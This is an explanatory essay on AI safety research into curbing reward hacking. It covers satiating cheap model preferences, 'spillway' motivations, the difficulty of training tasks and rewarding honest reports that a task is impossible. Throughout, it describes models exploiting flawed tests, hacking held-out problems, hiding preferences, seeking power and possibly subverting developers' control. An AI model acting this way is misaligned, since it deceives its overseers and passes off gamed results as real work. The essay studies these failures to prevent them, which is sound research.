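A model that pursues reward has a reason to cheat when honest work earns nothing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes to remove this reason by satisfying the model's preferences when this takes few resources. For example, if a model's only preference is for a high score on its current task, developers can give it one without changing the model they use. They would stop satisfying its preferences if they caught it undermining their control.

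They first have to find out how much to pay. Redwood Research suggests offering the model a choice on a real task:

- a guaranteed payment $S$
- a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment

The developers vary $S$ until the model is roughly indifferent between $S$ and the gamble. Suppose the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the model and the best one is worth 1. The gamble is then worth 0.99, so $S$ must be worth 0.99 too. If the best outcome is a reward of 1 and the model values reward in proportion to its size, $S$ is a reward of 0.99. If each extra unit of reward matters less to the model, so that a reward $r$ is worth $\sqrt r$, $S$ is about 0.98. Developers would repeat the test on different kinds of task, because the answer may vary.

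Now suppose that the model could instead try to take the best outcome by subverting its developers, with a probability of success $p$. Failure leaves it with the neutral outcome. If it believes with probability $c$ that the developers will pay as promised, and non-payment is worth 0, it gains from subversion only when

$$p > 0.99\,c$$

A model that fully trusts the developers needs a 99% chance of success, while one that trusts them 60% needs 59%. Without the payment, a model with an impossible task would gain from any chance of success.

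Raising the guaranteed share of reward above 99% makes subversion less attractive but leaves less reward to offer as a bonus for good work. Redwood Research raises this weaker incentive as the most disputed objection to the scheme. A coding agent whose code has failed its tests ten times might keep trying only because success brings reward, and might give up if most of the reward is already guaranteed. Developers could measure the loss of effort before relying on the scheme, or train the model to work hard while satiated. But that training might make the model care more about success again, so that the guaranteed reward no longer satisfies it.

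A model may also have aims that developers can't easily satisfy. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is an ambition to gain power, satisfying the 90% leaves the ambition to drive its behaviour. Redwood Research replies that the model would still have a reward to lose if it were caught, and that power-seeking is easier to catch than helpful work. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so developers would need independent evidence about the model's remaining aims.

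Finally, the model may hide its preferences or doubt the offer. The proposed remedy is for developers to watch its choices more than its statements and always pay what they promise, even in experiments. This difficulty arose in an informal trial of two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The model mostly denied having preferences that a payment could satisfy, though in one conversation it chose a donation to charity. Two conversations are too few to show whether it has any such preferences.

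### When an agent can satisfy itself

A reward with an upper limit might seem safe, because an agent can gain only so much by exploiting it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this assumption with small agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for the task, the agents earned reward for relieving three simulated needs, each of which started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive $D$ was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75, and the reward at each step was the fall in $D$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

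$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, they learned it in none of the 20 runs with the action and all 20 without it.

The agents failed even though they could have earned more by reaching the goal than by only resetting. On each of 200 sampled layouts, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and then reaching the goal, about twice the most it could earn without reaching the goal. The learning algorithm, PPO, did not find this policy, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. An agent can therefore fail to learn the best policy under a reward function even when that policy is harmless.

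A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the reset action raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3 out of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20. Under the same settings, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and all 20 succeeded when agents were also rewarded for relieving needs but had no reset action. The reward for relieving needs harmed learning only when agents could get it by resetting with little or no penalty.

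These agents learned from scratch and were far simpler than language models. Under Redwood Research's proposal, developers would also make the payments themselves, usually to a model that had finished training. The experiment is therefore a reason to be careful about who controls the payment, but it doesn't test the proposal.

### Giving hacking a harmless motive

Satiation can't stop an exploit that a model uses out of habit. If a coding agent always ends the test program early, a guaranteed score gives it no reason to change. Anders therefore proposes that, before reinforcement learning, developers teach the model a "spillway" motivation, named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. The model would learn to want a high score on its current task, as its developers define the score, and nothing beyond that task.

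When an exploit earns reward in training, the update should strengthen this limited motive rather than more dangerous ones. After training, the developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Developers could combine a spillway, which relies on what the model has learned beforehand, with inoculation prompting, which works through the prompt during training.

A guaranteed score differs from having no grader. As the previous section showed, a model that pursues only reward ranks its actions in the same order however unlikely it thinks reward is. A guarantee makes every action equally good, provided that the model believes it. If the model thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the promise is false, the expected score of action $a$ is

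$$(1-\varepsilon)\times 1 + \varepsilon\, r(a)$$

where $r(a)$ is the score the action would otherwise earn. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an exploit that would raise the score from 0 to 1 gains the model only 0.05. Even a weak motive to help the user could outweigh that, but a model with no other motives would still cheat.

The proposal therefore depends on good motives surviving training. Anders recognises that score-seeking might displace them, since a model could earn full reward on every task through score-seeking alone. Score-seeking might also lead the model to start hacking sooner, and the model might not use its new skills fully once its score is guaranteed. A model that pursues score across all tasks can plan better than one with a collection of habits, which would make it more dangerous if the motive turned out less limited than intended. Anders presents the spillway as a backup for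 cases where developers can't be confident of producing an aligned model.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes a first experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model with a spillway motivation. They then gave it 200 worked examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score and decides to hack. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems, each with one wrong test, telling it in the prompt that its score was not guaranteed. On held-out problems, they told the model that its score was guaranteed.

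| Preparation and prompt in training | Hacking rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and worked examples | About 10% |
| Spillway documents without the examples | About 100% |
| Best inoculation prompt that did not describe the hack | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that described the exact hack | About 0% |

The comparison is biased towards the spillway, because the models with inoculation prompts had no preparation before reinforcement learning. A prompt that describes the exact hack also has limited use, because developers who know the hack could usually detect or block it. The worked examples had a similar advantage, since they showed the same kind of hack that training later rewarded.

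The model may simply have learned to hack when the prompt says its score is not guaranteed and to stop when the wording changes, in which case the 10% rate would not show that the guarantee satisfied a motive. Commenters on *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* suggested testing the model on the training prompt with only a few key words changed, such as those that say whether the score is guaranteed. They also asked how often a model would hack after training with neither treatment.

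Another result suggests that the model did not have the intended motive. Without a guaranteed score, it hacked even on simple tasks with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned the same score. A score-seeker that also wanted to help would have solved those tasks honestly. The experiment also could not show whether guaranteeing the score makes a model less useful, because all the training tasks were flawed and taught it nothing useful.

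### Keeping tasks within reach

Agents are less likely to use exploits when honest work succeeds reasonably often, as Wu and Tang's experiments with easier problems showed. Prime Intellect, an AI company, likewise reports from its own experiments on reward hacking that agents hack least on moderately difficult tasks and that hacking becomes dominant when tasks are too hard.

Very easy tasks teach the model less. If a model solves a task 95% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in 44% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. At a success rate of 50%, this almost never happens. Tasks of medium difficulty therefore give the model more to learn from and less reason to hack. Developers can keep the difficulty in this range by switching to harder tasks as the model improves.

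Models that behave well on manageable tasks may not do so on hard ones. Thaman made each task harder without changing the available exploits, and all 13 models used exploits more often. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Chance could explain the increase for Sonnet alone, but it is unlikely to explain an increase in all 13 models.

Exploits also became more common in chains of five or more steps. The fifth step was the first that agents could not check, because the grader used hidden data. This suggests that developers should let agents test their own work where possible, although agents can more easily write special cases for tests they can see.

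### Rewarding honest reports of impossibility

If a task turns out to be impossible, no choice of difficulty helps, but developers could reward the agent for reporting that the task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models permission to stop greatly reduced cheating in some of them, but they changed only the test and did not train the models. Published experiments that train models with this reward are hard to find, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

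Suppose a solved task earns 1, a correct report of impossibility earns $c$, and a false report earns nothing. The agent thinks the task is impossible with probability $q$, and it would solve a possible version with probability $s$. Reporting earns more on average than trying when

$$q\,c > (1-q)\,s$$

With $c = 1$ and $s = 0.8$, the agent should report once it thinks the task is at least 44% likely to be impossible. If the task is hard and $s$ is 0.2, the threshold falls to 17%. Agents trained on this reward would therefore learn to give up too soon on the tasks where persistence matters most. Subtracting 1 for a false report raises the threshold on the hard task to 55%.

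Rewarding reports won't stop cheating if exploits still earn reward. An undetected exploit earns 1 whether or not the task is possible, while a report earns $qc$ on average, where $q$ is the agent's probability that the task is impossible and $c$ is the reward for a correct report. With $q = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, reporting earns more than exploiting only if developers catch and refuse to reward more than half of all exploits. Even an agent that is certain the task is impossible gains nothing by reporting it instead of exploiting unless $c$ is above 1 or some exploits are caught.

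Rewarding agents for reporting impossible tasks also requires developers to know which tasks are impossible. If every report is rewarded, the agent can exploit this by reporting solvable tasks as impossible. Making the reward small does not necessarily help, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group. If one attempt reports that a task is impossible and the other 15 fail, the report gets an advantage of 3.87 whether its reward is 1 or 0.1. If one of those 15 attempts solves the task instead, a report with a reward of 0.1 gets an advantage of only 0.13. A small reward for every report would thus do little harm on tasks the agent sometimes solves, but on hard ones it could teach the agent to give up before it ever finds a solution.

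Developers could avoid this by training on matched pairs of tasks, one solvable and one made impossible, and rewarding reports only on the impossible version. ImpossibleBench and Cheng and colleagues' missing-tool tasks show how to produce such pairs. Both collections contain errors, so developers would have to check the labels. They would also need to measure how often the trained agent gives up on solvable tasks, since an agent that reports almost everything as impossible could also have a high rate of correct reports.
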